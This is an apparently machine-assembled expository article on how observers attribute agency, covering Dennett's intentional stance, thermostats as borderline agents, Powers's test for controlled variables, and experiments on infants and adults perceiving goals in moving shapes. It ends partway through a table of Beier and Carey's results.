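# How observers attribute agency: inferring a controller, a richer agent, or several agents

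## The three stances and the thermostat

To attribute agency to a thing is to describe it as pursuing goals, and often as holding beliefs, in order to explain or predict what it does. People describe one another this way, as well as pets, insects, companies, chess programs and sometimes cars that will not start. Each of these can also be described by its mechanism, without mentioning goals. Psychologists study when human observers choose one description over the other. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to define a test that an ideal observer could apply. Philosophers argue over whether a description in terms of goals can be correct or only convenient.

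Most of this work goes back to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called stances.

### Three ways to predict one device

An old-fashioned thermostat hangs on a living-room wall, with its dial set to 20 degrees Celsius. Behind the dial is a strip of two metals that shrink by different amounts as they cool, which makes the strip bend. When it bends far enough, it touches a contact and the boiler starts. On a January morning, somebody opens a window. What will the thermostat do?

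An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For a thermostat, that means finding out the strip's stiffness, how much each metal shrinks per degree, the width of the gap to the contact and how fast the air is cooling, then calculating when the strip will close the gap. The physical sciences assume that this method always works in principle, but the observer seldom has the measurements, although a cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner is using a modest version of it.

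The design stance takes less work. The observer ignores the metal strip and predicts the system from what its makers built it to do or, for a heart or a kidney, from what it evolved to do. With the dial at 20, the observer expects the heating to come on a little below that. The same prediction holds for a thermostat with an electronic sensor instead of a strip. But design-stance predictions hold only while the device is in working order. Dennett gives the example of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, whose behavior the observer has to predict from physics.

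The intentional stance consists in predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett gave the procedure in steps, which run as follows for the thermostat:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The thermostat ought to believe that the room is too cold, and that the boiler warms rooms.
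3. Work out which goals it ought to have, on the same grounds. It ought to want the room near 20 degrees.
4. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs. It will switch the boiler on.

This recipe depends heavily on the word "ought", and Dennett supplied rules for applying it. The observer attributes to the system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. The thermostat has had contact with the air at one spot on one wall, so the observer attributes to it a belief about the temperature there and none about the window. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which mostly starts from true beliefs. If a lamp stands under the thermostat and the room stays cold, an observer can say that the device wrongly believes the room is warm because the air around it really is warm. The observer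 starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward where the facts require it.

This procedure gives predictions about people and chess computers that an observer could hardly get in any other way. A typical chess position allows very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, and an observer who assumes that the opponent wants to win can ignore the rest. The procedure adds almost nothing for the thermostat, because the observer could already predict its behavior from the design stance. Dennett called the intentional reading of a simple thermostat a handy crutch for people with limited mechanical aptitude, one that engineers can do without.

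### System, policy, controller

A system is whatever part of the world the observer has picked out to explain, and its boundary is where the observer separates it from its environment. Inputs cross the boundary into the system, and outputs cross it into the environment. If the system is only the thermostat box on the wall, the input is the air temperature and the output is an open or closed contact. If the observer also includes the boiler, the output is heat. Formal work usually takes the boundary as given. For example, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from "a clearly identified system" that receives an input and returns an output at each tick of a clock.

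A policy is the rule that maps what a system has sensed to what it does. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, described a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above the setting, turns it on one degree below, and leaves it as it is in between. Even this simple policy depends on past readings, because between the limits the heat may be on or off, depending on which limit the room last crossed. A policy also determines what the device would do in situations that may never occur, such as a heat wave.

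A controller is a system that senses a variable and acts to keep it near a set value, called the reference value. A thermostat connected to a working boiler is a controller, and calling it one doesn't require any view about minds. A disturbance changes the state of the world without changing the effects of the system's actions. The open window is a disturbance because the room loses heat, but the boiler still warms it. Here, "richer agent" means a system that an observer credits with more than feedback around a fixed value, such as learning, beliefs or planning.

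### Why the thermostat is the borderline case

Orseau and his co-authors borrow three examples from Dennett: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. The thermostat falls between the other two. A falling stone follows a parabola. An observer could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it takes that particular curve, which Newton's laws give directly. As their own example of a game-playing computer, Orseau and his co-authors chose AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its components, a network that picks moves without searching ahead, already plays at a high level. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but an observer can describe its goal in a few words by saying that it wants to win.

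A thermostat can be described by a rule, "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "Keep the temperature close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally short and simple, so Orseau and colleagues put the device on a "knife edge". This is presumably because the thermostat has only one way to reach its goal. Stating a goal makes a description shorter when it replaces a long list of different actions for different circumstances.

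McCarthy wrote out the ascription in full to show how little it contains. His thermostat has three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, the weather, or who won the battle of Waterloo. He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to understand thermostats, but maintained, partly to provoke, that doing so is legitimate. His best argument is that different models measure and represent temperature in different ways, while the three beliefs and the goal stay the same across nearly all of them. He also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. It still "knows" whether the room is too cold, and describing it this way may help with the repair by directing attention away from the sensor.

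Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought this too permissive. He proposed a "unity condition", under which talk of wants and thoughts is legitimate only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition because only the notion of getting food unites what it does. A sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of one particular chemical fails it, because one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement and mentioning food adds nothing. The thermostat fails for the same reason. Bennett allowed that the matter is one of degree, but something can still rank too low to qualify at all.

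McCarthy's point about the whole class of thermostats is not a full answer to this. The ascribed beliefs do unite something, but they unite many devices, where Bennett was asking about the many episodes in the career of one. Besides, a design-stance description ("it turns the heating on when the room is colder than the dial setting") covers the same class of devices just as well. On the evidence of its behaviour, then, the thermostat permits the intentional stance without giving an observer much reason to take it. Dennett would largely agree. He called it about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention, and pointed out that the same control mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so that its "belief" is hardly about temperature at all. (He went on to imagine a thermostat with more and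 more senses, for which this would cease to be true.)

### Agents "as if"

Whether a thermostat is an agent has been disputed for decades. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts simple feedback systems as agents, while the philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske held that such systems at most behave like agents in some respects. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports that the standard classification in artificial intelligence places the thermostat at the lowest level, as a "simple reflex agent", but the paper itself reserves the word "agent" for something more demanding. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) denies the thermostat true agency because it merely reacts, with no internal dynamics for evaluating alternative possibilities.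 According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat has a set point but no means of appraising what matters, so it is a delegated system but not a delegated agent.

These writers disagree mainly about what the word "agent" should require, since nobody disputes how a thermostat works. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) recommend one way to proceed without settling this, which is to ask only whether a system behaves as if it were an agent. They stay agnostic about whether a "true" agent must meet further criteria. They argue that even if the sceptics are right and the thermostat lacks something important, a theory of the sense in which it behaves like an agent is still worth having.

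Their version compares a system's behaviour with what a theory of ideal rationality would prescribe. Roughly, the observer knows the system's policy and looks for an imagined environment and a success event such that no other policy would make success more probable. If the observer finds such a pair, they can consistently treat the system as though it believed it was in that environment and was trying to bring about that success. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the mathematical companion paper, states that the stance is optional and that a given system will in general admit many such readings.

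Every system admits at least one such attribution, though it may be trivial. An observer can always suppose that the system believes it must do exactly what it does or else lose all hope of success. Dennett had made the same point informally by crediting a lectern with the belief that it stood at the centre of the civilized world and a strong desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett thought the lectern didn't qualify because everyone already knew what it would do and had tailored the beliefs to fit. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has, as yet, no way of ranking one attribution above another. "As-if" agency therefore gives the attribution a clear meaning, but other considerations are needed to distinguish thermostats from lecterns.

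### Four separate questions

Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, cognitive scientists at Linköping University in Sweden, found that research on people and robots kept running several questions together. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four of them:

- Is it useful to predict the thing's behaviour by attributing mental states to it?
- Does it really have a mind?
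- Do people believe that it has one?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to it?

The answers to these questions can differ. Someone watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks who have stolen his popcorn explains the chase by his anger, while knowing that a drawing doesn't feel anger. People may deny that a robot has a mind shortly after describing its behaviour in mental terms. The available wording also matters. In one set of experiments, respondents who could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified the location" preferred the second. So a householder who says that the thermostat thinks it is summer has answered the fourth question, but not the second or third.

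The first question needs its own measurement, since an observer may ascribe mental states freely without predicting any better. Thellman and Ziemke suggest the false-belief task from developmental psychology. A participant sees an agent observe a situation, sees the situation change while the agent is away, and then predicts what the agent will do when it returns. True beliefs make a poor test because the belief and the facts lead to the same prediction. In 2019 they judged that the usefulness of the intentional stance toward robots remained largely unassessed, despite ample evidence that people take it.

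Dennett would not entirely separate the two questions. In his view, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional strategy reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour, so a good enough answer to the first question settles the second. One can find the strategy useful without accepting this conclusion.

McCarthy's house had one thermostat upstairs and one downstairs, each controlling the flow of hot water to its floor, and a third that controlled the furnace and kept the central reservoir hot. When the upstairs grew too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a valve had stuck. He treated the thermostats as separate believers while looking for the fault, but a few lines later he described the whole installation as a single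 system that lacked the knowledge that it could not shut off the water. The pipes and wires were the same in both descriptions. The example leaves open what evidence should lead an observer to infer a controller rather than a mechanism, or a richer agent rather than a controller, and what determines how many agents there are.

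## Recognising a controller by disturbing the system

McCarthy knew which thermostat controlled what because he knew his own house. A stranger could find out whether something controls the temperature there by opening a window in January and watching a thermometer. If the room cools as much as the heat loss would predict, nothing is opposing the cold, but if it hardly cools, something probably is. This test relies on an idea that goes back to wartime engineering, that purpose shows in the correction of errors.

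### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering writes that this work led to a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies the behaviour of objects by their inputs and outputs, ignoring what is inside them. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy of its own output, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as in the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The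 behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense. A clock's is not, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position. A gun's is not either, because it can just as well be fired at random.

The torpedo uses negative feedback: its present distance from the goal governs what it does next, and signals from the target restrain any movement that would overshoot. Rosenblueth and his co-authors held that all purposeful behaviour needs such signals at some time, though not always during the movement. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast for its eye to correct the movement. Feedback can also fail when a machine over-corrects, so that it swings further each time and misses. They compared this with patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

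The essay gave no procedure for finding out what a thing's goal is. Its authors granted that their definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because they thought the concept useful. William Powers, a control engineer, supplied a procedure. According to The Psychologist magazine, he had worked closely with feedback devices during and after the war and saw that he needed to apply the cyberneticists' ideas differently.

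Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, objected to Wiener's 1948 diagram of a control system, which shows an arrow marked "input" entering the system. The arrow stands for the reference value, which the user of an artificial device sets from outside, but psychologists took it for a sensory stimulus. In a living thing, nobody outside can set the reference directly. Sensory input enters at another point in the loop, where the effects of the organism's actions combine with disturbances, which the diagram left out. Powers concluded that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. For example, a boiler may run for ten minutes or ten hours while the temperature at the sensor stays the same. To find a goal, an observer should therefore look for something that stays the same when it ought to have changed.

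### The arithmetic of a cold day

Take a room with a heater whose output rises in proportion to the shortfall, instead of switching on and off as McCarthy's did. Let a be the outside temperature, x the room temperature and r the reference value on the dial. Without heating, the room would settle at a. The heater adds h degrees to that:

x = a + h

h = g(r − x)

The number g is the gain, the degrees of warming that the heater supplies for each degree of shortfall. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = a + gr − gx, and collecting the terms in x gives the temperature at which the room settles:

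x = (a + gr)/(1 + g)

With the dial set to 20 and a gain of 20, the room settles at 400/21, or 19.05 degrees, when it is 0 degrees outside. If the outside temperature falls to −10, the room settles at 390/21, or 18.57 degrees. The room cools by only 10/21 of a degree, about 0.48, because the heater's contribution rises from 19.05 degrees to 28.57. With a gain of zero, the room would cool by the full 10 degrees.

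Powers derived a general version for any system whose output can affect its own input, without assuming that the system controls anything. The effect of a disturbance depends on the loop gain, which is how strongly the output responds to the input multiplied by how strongly the input responds to the output. If the loop gain is zero, the disturbance has its full effect. If it is negative, as in the heated room, where it is −20, the effect shrinks. If it is positive, the system amplifies the disturbance. Powers expected few such systems in nature because any useful amount of positive feedback brings a system close to instability. For the people in his experiments, he estimated a loop gain of −30 or stronger, which leaves at most about 3 percent of the disturbance's effect.

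The room never quite reaches 20 degrees, because this kind of heater runs only when the room is below its reference value. A variable controlled this way therefore settles only near its reference value, but an observer can calculate that value exactly. Dividing the predicted fall of 10 degrees by the measured fall of 0.476 gives 21, so the gain is 20. With that gain, the reading of 19.05 implies a reference of 20. Powers described a more direct method for an animal that presses a lever for food, in which the experimenter drops free pellets into the dish. The animal should press less as the free supply grows, and stop when that supply alone matches its reference rate of feeding. The equivalent measurement for the room is the outdoor temperature at which the heater stops running.

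A good controller is also easy to misread. The heater's output follows the weather closely, while the room temperature hardly moves. The thermostat has no sensor outdoors, so the weather can affect the boiler only through the indoor temperature. But in a real house, where cooking and open doors add half a degree of their own, the records would show a strong correlation between fuel use and outdoor temperature and very little between fuel use and indoor temperature. An observer would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the weather drives the boiler and that the indoor temperature is irrelevant. Powers called this the behavioural illusion and thought that psychologists made the same mistake whenever they treated a disturbance as a stimulus. The illusion follows from the algebra, but a few laboratory tasks are weak support for his broader claim that it undermined the basis of experimental psychology.

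### The test for the controlled variable

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, an article for the home-computing magazine BYTE, set out his test in nine steps and illustrated it with a life-sized statue that somehow resists being pushed over. Slightly condensed, the steps run as follows:

1. Guess a variable. It has to be something that can change, such as the angle at which the statue stands. Nobody controls "a car", only its speed, direction, dirtiness and so on.
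2. Predict how far a disturbance would move the variable if no control system were acting. Ordinary mechanics gives the tilt to expect from a push of a given strength.
3. Apply disturbances of various sizes and in various directions.
4. Compare. If the statue tilts as far as predicted, stop, because there is no sign of control. If it tilts much less, look for what is pushing back. An iron rod behind the statue would mean only that the prediction had left something out. A base that tips against every push by just the right amount calls for further inquiry.
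5. Check that the system both affects the variable and senses it. Wires lead from the motors under the base to a black box. To find the sensor, block the candidates one at a time. Covering a nearby photocell merely turns on the floodlights, and the statue still resists. Disconnecting four strain gauges in the base lets the push succeed.
6. Revise the guess if necessary. The strain gauges register where the weight bears on the base, so the system may be controlling that, and the upright posture that a human visitor notices may only go along with it.

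If nobody finds a sensor, Powers concludes that a control system has not been proved to exist, but he does not rule one out.

The last step matters because one disturbance can move two variables together. An open window cools both the room and the air around the thermostat, so an observer can't tell which temperature the thermostat controls. A lamp under the thermostat heats mainly the air around it. The thermostat then keeps that air near 20 degrees and lets the rest of the room go cold.

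An observer learns less from a failed test than from a passed one. With a gain of 0.1, the room would cool by 9.1 degrees instead of 10, a difference that is easy to miss, and a heater already at full power can't produce more heat. The reference value may also be changing. In one of his experiments, Powers asked people to keep a cursor moving in a slow rhythm on a screen. When random disturbances began to push the cursor, its rhythm continued and the people's hand movements became irregular. An observer who had tested only whether the cursor stayed still would have found no control.

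### Reading a purpose from a screen

The BYTE article also explained how to try the test at home. Three cursors drift from side to side, each under its own slow disturbance, and one handle moves all three (the middle one in the opposite direction). For a cursor that moves with the handle, position is the sum of disturbance and handle, C = D + H. A person who holds that cursor at zero must keep H equal to −D, so the handle's recorded position mirrors a disturbance the person never sees. Powers gave typical correlations of 0.995 between handle and disturbance and about 0.1 between handle and cursor.

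In an earlier version with four cursors, Powers worked out how much each cursor would vary if the hand and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with how much it did vary. This gave a "stability factor", which is zero where there is no control and negative where the person is stabilising the cursor. It was −4 to −9 for the cursor the person had chosen. For the others it ranged between −1 and +1 in short runs and came close to zero only in runs of ten minutes. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the person's control of it, while covering the others made no difference. Participants could also control things other than single cursors, such as the difference in height between two or the alignment of three. Powers counted 16 such stable arrangements, though the handle allowed only one at a time.

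Richard Marken, a psychologist who has worked with Powers's theory for decades, turned the method into a game. His *The Test for the Controlled Variable* describes a demonstration in which three characters move about a screen and the mouse moves all of them together. The player silently picks one and steers it away from a stream of oncoming doughnuts, or into them. Someone watching the characters cannot tell which one the player has picked. The program knows the disturbance it adds to each character, and it continuously computes the correlation between that disturbance and the character's actual movement. The player has to cancel the disturbance to the chosen character, so that character has the lowest correlation, and the program changes it into a different figure. The player can then switch to another character and see whether the program detects the change.

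Correlation works better as a test for human players than it would for the heated room. In the room's formula, x rises and falls exactly in step with a, only much less, so the two are perfectly correlated even at a gain of 20. Powers's data suggested that a player's hand keeps moving as long as any error remains. A controller of that type lags behind rapid changes rather than letting through a fixed fraction of every disturbance, so the movement it fails to cancel has little to do with the disturbance's size. When the type of system is unknown, it is safer to compare the sizes of the predicted and actual effects, as Powers's steps require.

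In a companion demonstration, *Detection of Intention*, the user is the observer. Three cars follow a red one, but only one does so on purpose. The three look alike until the user changes the red car's path. The car that is controlling its position behind the red one then changes path too.

People who can only watch are bad at working out what someone is controlling. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard, each holding a pen in one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot, which meant matching every movement of the other pen with an equal and opposite one. None of the 102 volunteers at university open days guessed the instruction. In an online survey, 26 of the 203 people new to the video (13 percent) did. Many thought the person was drawing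 something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Telling viewers to watch the knot didn't help. Of the 40 given that advice, 5 got it right, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the pen.

Some viewers answered that the person on the left was doing the opposite of the person on the right, which Willett and colleagues counted as a mistake. They built a computer model that sensed only the knot's distance from the dot, and its pen movements correlated at .98 with the real ones, so mirroring the other pen could be a side effect of controlling that distance. But while only the other pen disturbs the knot, a rule of moving opposite to that pen would produce much the same drawing, so the model's good fit doesn't show which rule the person was following. The experimenters could mark the answer wrong because they knew the instruction. To tell the two rules apart, an observer who didn't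 know it would have to pull the knot aside with a third band or hide the knot.

### A ball in a bowl

If someone flicks a ball that is resting at the bottom of a bowl, it rolls up the side and back again, and friction eventually brings it to rest where it started. A pendulum also settles back to its starting position after a push, but hardly anyone would say that either has a goal.

A system's return to its earlier state after a single flick is weak evidence of a controller, since an unheated room also returns to the outdoor temperature after a stove burns out. Powers's experiments used disturbances that went on acting. Under a steady sideways push, a ball in a bowl comes to rest partway up the side, and a pendulum in a steady wind hangs at an angle. A steeper bowl or a heavier bob makes the shift smaller, and it can in principle be as small as the shift in a heated room. Suppose a spring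 holds a block in place and a steady push moves the block 10 centimetres. Adding a second spring alongside it, twenty times as stiff, makes the total stiffness 21 times as great, so the same push moves the block 10/21 of a centimetre, or about 0.48. An observer cannot tell this spring from a heater with a gain of 20 by the size of the effect alone.

A chemical buffer is a more impressive case. A litre of water containing 0.1 mole each of acetic acid and its salt, acetate, has a pH of about 4.76. Adding 0.01 mole of hydrochloric acid lowers the pH only to about 4.67, because the acetate takes up nearly all the added hydrogen ions. Without the buffer, the same amount of acid would lower water of the same starting pH to about 2. The buffered pH doesn't return to its starting value afterwards, but the comparison in step 4 can detect only that it has hardly moved.

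Powers handles these cases through the prediction. An observer who knows about the bowl, the second spring or the acetate will predict a small movement, find one, and stop the test, as with the iron rod behind the statue. This gives the right answers, but it relies heavily on the condition that the observer predicts what would happen with no control system acting. A physicist who knew everything about the room, including the heater, would predict its half-degree fall just as exactly. To get the intended result, the observer has to include the bowl in the prediction but leave out the heater, and needs some reason for treating them differently.

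### Energy, sensing and routes

One possible reason is the source of the energy. The push that moved the ball up the side of the bowl supplied the energy for it to roll back, while the open window supplied none of the gas that the boiler burns. Rosenblueth and colleagues used this difference in their 1943 essay to separate passive from active behaviour, and they classed a bird's soaring flight as passive because the bird controls energy that stays outside it. Yet a soaring bird that holds its course through gusts would surely pass Powers's test. A candle flame burns its own wax and straightens up after leaning over in a draught, but nothing in it controls its angle. Controllers commonly have a separate supply of energy, but an observer can't tell from its presence or absence whether something is a controller.

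Separate sensing is a better way to tell the thermostat from the bowl and the buffer. Suppose someone seals the thermostat's sensor in a flask that keeps it at its last temperature. The heater, radiators and walls are unchanged, and the heater carries on at the same output, but a 10-degree fall outdoors now cools the room by the full 10 degrees. The bowl has no sensor to seal off. Its slope responds to the ball's position simply by being under the ball, so an observer can remove that response only by removing the slope. In the buffer, the hydrogen ions are both the variable in question and the substance that reacts with the acetate. There is therefore a reason to leave the heater out of the prediction and keep the bowl in, because the heater's response to the cold runs through a link that an observer can break while leaving the means of heating intact. But someone has to find that link. Cardboard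 was enough for a cursor, but the sensor in a cell or a company may be much harder to locate, and Powers's test remains unfinished until someone finds it.

The biologist Daniel McShea characterises goal-directed behaviour by persistence and plasticity. A persistent system returns to its course toward the goal after being knocked off it, and a plastic one reaches the goal from many different starting points. Both properties come in degrees, and Lee and McShea have tried to turn them into quantities that biologists can measure. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has some of each, since it recovers from a knock and reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim. Any score must also depend on which knocks and starting points the observer includes. If they all keep the ball inside the bowl, it could well score higher than a slow thermostat.

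A stricter test would require that the system can use different means, not only different paths. If someone fixes a ridge across the bowl, the ball stays behind it, whereas a dog would go round. Similarly, if someone smothers the radiator with a mattress, the thermostat has no other way to heat the room. Requiring a choice of means may therefore help to separate richer agents from controllers, much as Bennett's unity condition did, but it does not distinguish the thermostat from the ball.

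Another option is to use a definition that includes the ball in a bowl. Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that contains both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing being optimized, and that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations despite perturbations. The definition has to cover processes such as a team of people building a house. It doesn't require a sensor or a line between what steers and what is steered, so the ball and bowl together qualify. *Defining optimization* describes this as a common difficulty, since most definitions count any system with an attractor (a state to which neighbouring states lead), although people are usually interested in optimization because it seems unusual or impressive. Flint's definition captures what a heated room and a ball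 in a bowl have in common, but it is too broad for someone who wants to know whether anything is controlling the room.

### What a passed test leaves open

If the room passes every step, the observer can say that something senses the temperature at a spot on the wall and acts to keep it near 20 degrees. The formula behind that conclusion has one fixed reference value and one fixed gain, so the result is not evidence of learning. Powers used practised participants because he wanted to study people who could already do the task. A controller that never changes would also press a lever less often when free pellets arrive, so the animal that does this may not have learned that the effort is unnecessary. Recovery after a change of mechanism, such as a heater that starts to cool, would be a different kind of evidence.

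The test doesn't establish beliefs either, unless one counts the sensor's reading as a belief. The model that closely matched the pen movements consisted of two feedback loops, one for the knot's horizontal distance from the dot and one for its vertical distance, and it represented nothing about the person at the other end of the bands. McCarthy could describe the heated room as believing that it is too cold, but the temperatures in the test would be the same whether or not he did.

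A steady temperature also doesn't show how many controllers there are, since two heaters with a gain of 10 and the same reference value keep the room at the same temperature as one heater with a gain of 20. Powers describes a similar complication with his statue. After the experimenter disconnects the strain gauges and the statue begins to lean, an angry groundskeeper comes out of the bushes and arrests the experimenter. Powers remarked that the experimenter may have discovered another control system.

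## How infants and adults see goals in moving shapes

People usually attribute goals without the pushing and measuring that Powers's test requires. They watch something move for a few seconds and see it as chasing, fleeing or searching. They can be wrong, like the viewers of the rubber-band video who thought somebody was drawing a map of Crete. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tried to find out which features of a movement make it look goal-directed. They often use plain geometric shapes, which have no faces or familiar habits to suggest a goal.

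### Heider and Simmel's film

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time on a glass plate. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. The large triangle fights the small one, chases the disc inside the "house", gets shut in, comes out, chases the other two round the house and breaks its walls. Heider and Simmel summarized the film in words like these because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Orseau and colleagues also found it simpler to describe a Go program by its goal.

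In the first experiment, 34 undergraduate women saw the film twice and wrote down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly as people but in two cases as birds, and 19 told a connected story. The other woman described a "large solid triangle" entering a rectangle, but by the end she called the triangle "he".

A second group of 36 women were told to treat the shapes as persons, so the interesting result is how much they agreed. Of these women, 35 thought the large triangle was aggressive, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Half thought that two men were fighting over a woman. Some of this agreement arose because the women were asked why the two triangles fought. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and all but two again described human actions, but they agreed much less about the story. One woman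 described a jailbreak, and another described Man struggling with Fate. This group was also asked what kind of person each shape was, so only the first experiment shows that people describe the shapes in human terms without prompting.

Heider and Simmel tentatively suggested that sudden impacts made the triangles seem to fight, and that the small triangle and the disc seemed to be allies because they moved, arrived and left together. The film combines speed, contact, pursuit and confinement, so nobody can tell from it which of them matters. Later researchers varied them separately to find out.

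### Movement without a visible cause

In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed adults a single small shape that changed speed and direction halfway across an empty field. Viewers rated it as more alive when it turned more sharply or sped up more. An elongated shape also looked more alive if it pointed along its path.

One explanation is that a sudden turn suggests an internal source of energy. According to Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman, in *Distinguishing between animates and inanimates*, people see a moving object as inanimate when its path fits Newton's laws and as animate when the path violates them. This must mean an apparent violation, since animals also obey Newton's laws. A beetle turns by pushing against the ground with its legs, but a dot on a screen shows no source for the push. Gelman and her colleagues also hold that paths alone are ambiguous, for adults as well as infants.

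Tremoulet and Feldman, in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, later tested how surroundings affect whether a moving shape looks alive. A stationary dot on the shape's path made it look more alive, apparently because the shape seemed to be reacting to the dot. A small paddle placed where the shape turned made it look less alive, because the turn looked like a bounce. Viewers therefore seem to respond to the part of the movement that visible causes don't explain. Powers's test similarly compares the predicted and actual effects of a push, but here viewers make the prediction by eye.

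Observers use a rough intuitive physics when they judge whether a shape is animate. Pursuers look less animate when they stray from a direct chase, but Xu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Perceiving Animacy through Schematic Intuitive Physics*, found that they regained some of their apparent animacy when the straying had a physical explanation. The effect was stronger when the explanation followed a model from linguistics, in which one body has a tendency and another opposes it, than when it followed Newtonian physics.

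But a shape can look alive without giving any clue to a goal, as when it swerves across an empty screen. Several theorists have proposed that infants use self-started movement to decide which things to interpret in terms of goals. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, found that infants attribute goals more readily to things that move by themselves, but can also do so without seeing where the movement comes from.

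### Pursuit

A chase has an obvious goal. In 2009, Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl measured how directly one shape must pursue another before people notice the chase. Viewers watched several identical discs moving haphazardly. In some displays, one disc (the "wolf") pursued another (the "sheep"), and viewers had to say whether there was a chase.

The experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from a straight line to the sheep. At 0 degrees, the wolf always headed straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees, it could stray by up to 30 degrees on either side, and at the highest setting it moved at random. Viewers detected chases well up to about 30 degrees and much less well beyond that. In another task, participants steered the sheep and tried to avoid the wolf. A wolf at an intermediate setting was especially likely to catch the sheep because it still closed in but no longer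 looked as if it was.

This second task is valuable because it doesn't depend on what people say. Someone may write that a triangle is angry just because they enjoy the story. Failing to dodge the wolf shows that a person has not noticed the chase. The result also shows that perception can miss a real controller. At the intermediate setting, the wolf still corrects its course toward the sheep, so it is purposeful in the same sense as the target-seeking torpedo described by Rosenblueth and colleagues. An observer could detect this feedback by nudging the sheep and watching the wolf's average heading.

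A pursuer also tends to move when its target moves. The experiments in *The Role of Synchronous Motion in Perceiving Agency in Inanimate Entities* separated this synchrony from movement directed toward the other shape. Synchrony strengthened the effect of directed motion on whether people saw a chase. Each cue had a separate effect on whether people judged that the two shapes were interacting purposefully. The participants, tested in August 2024, were mostly white, highly educated and raised in the United States, so the study provides little evidence about whether people elsewhere would judge such interactions in the same way.

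### Responding in turn

Something that answers whenever it is spoken to must be registering at least part of what goes on around it. In 1998, Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed 12-month-old infants an unfamiliar, ambiguous object. One version had no face but beeped and flashed a light in reply to the infant's sounds and movements. When it later turned to one side, the infants looked in that direction, as they might follow a person's gaze. They did not do this when the object had no face and its beeps were unrelated to their behaviour. Johnson later found that infants also followed the object's turn when they had only watched it "converse" with an adult.

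Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, asked whether turn-taking alone was responsible in this second case. They tested 25 infants aged 12 to 13 months in each group. A faceless, furry, box-shaped object sat on a small stage and answered an experimenter with beeps and flashes for a minute. The timing of its replies was equivalent whether the experimenter talked to it, clapped his hands at it or knocked two sticks together. The experimenter then left the infant's view. The object turned to one side four times, and each time lamps on both sides came on. Each infant's score was the time spent looking in the direction of the turn minus the time spent looking the other way, so zero meant no preference.

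Beier and Carey also showed 89 adults a similar display, with a green object that had no fur, and asked them in writing what had happened and why it had turned. They counted how many adults used a plainly psychological term, such as "looking" or "wanting".

| What happened before the object turned | Infants' average score | Adults using psychological terms |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter talked and smiled at the object, which replied | 2.56; 2.10 in a repeat | 11 of 19 |
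| He clapped his hands and smiled at it, and it replied | 2.05 | – |
| He knocked sticks together, watching it with a neutral face, and it replied | −0.49 | 2 of 17 |
| He knocked sticks together, watching his own hands, and it replied | 0.07 | – |
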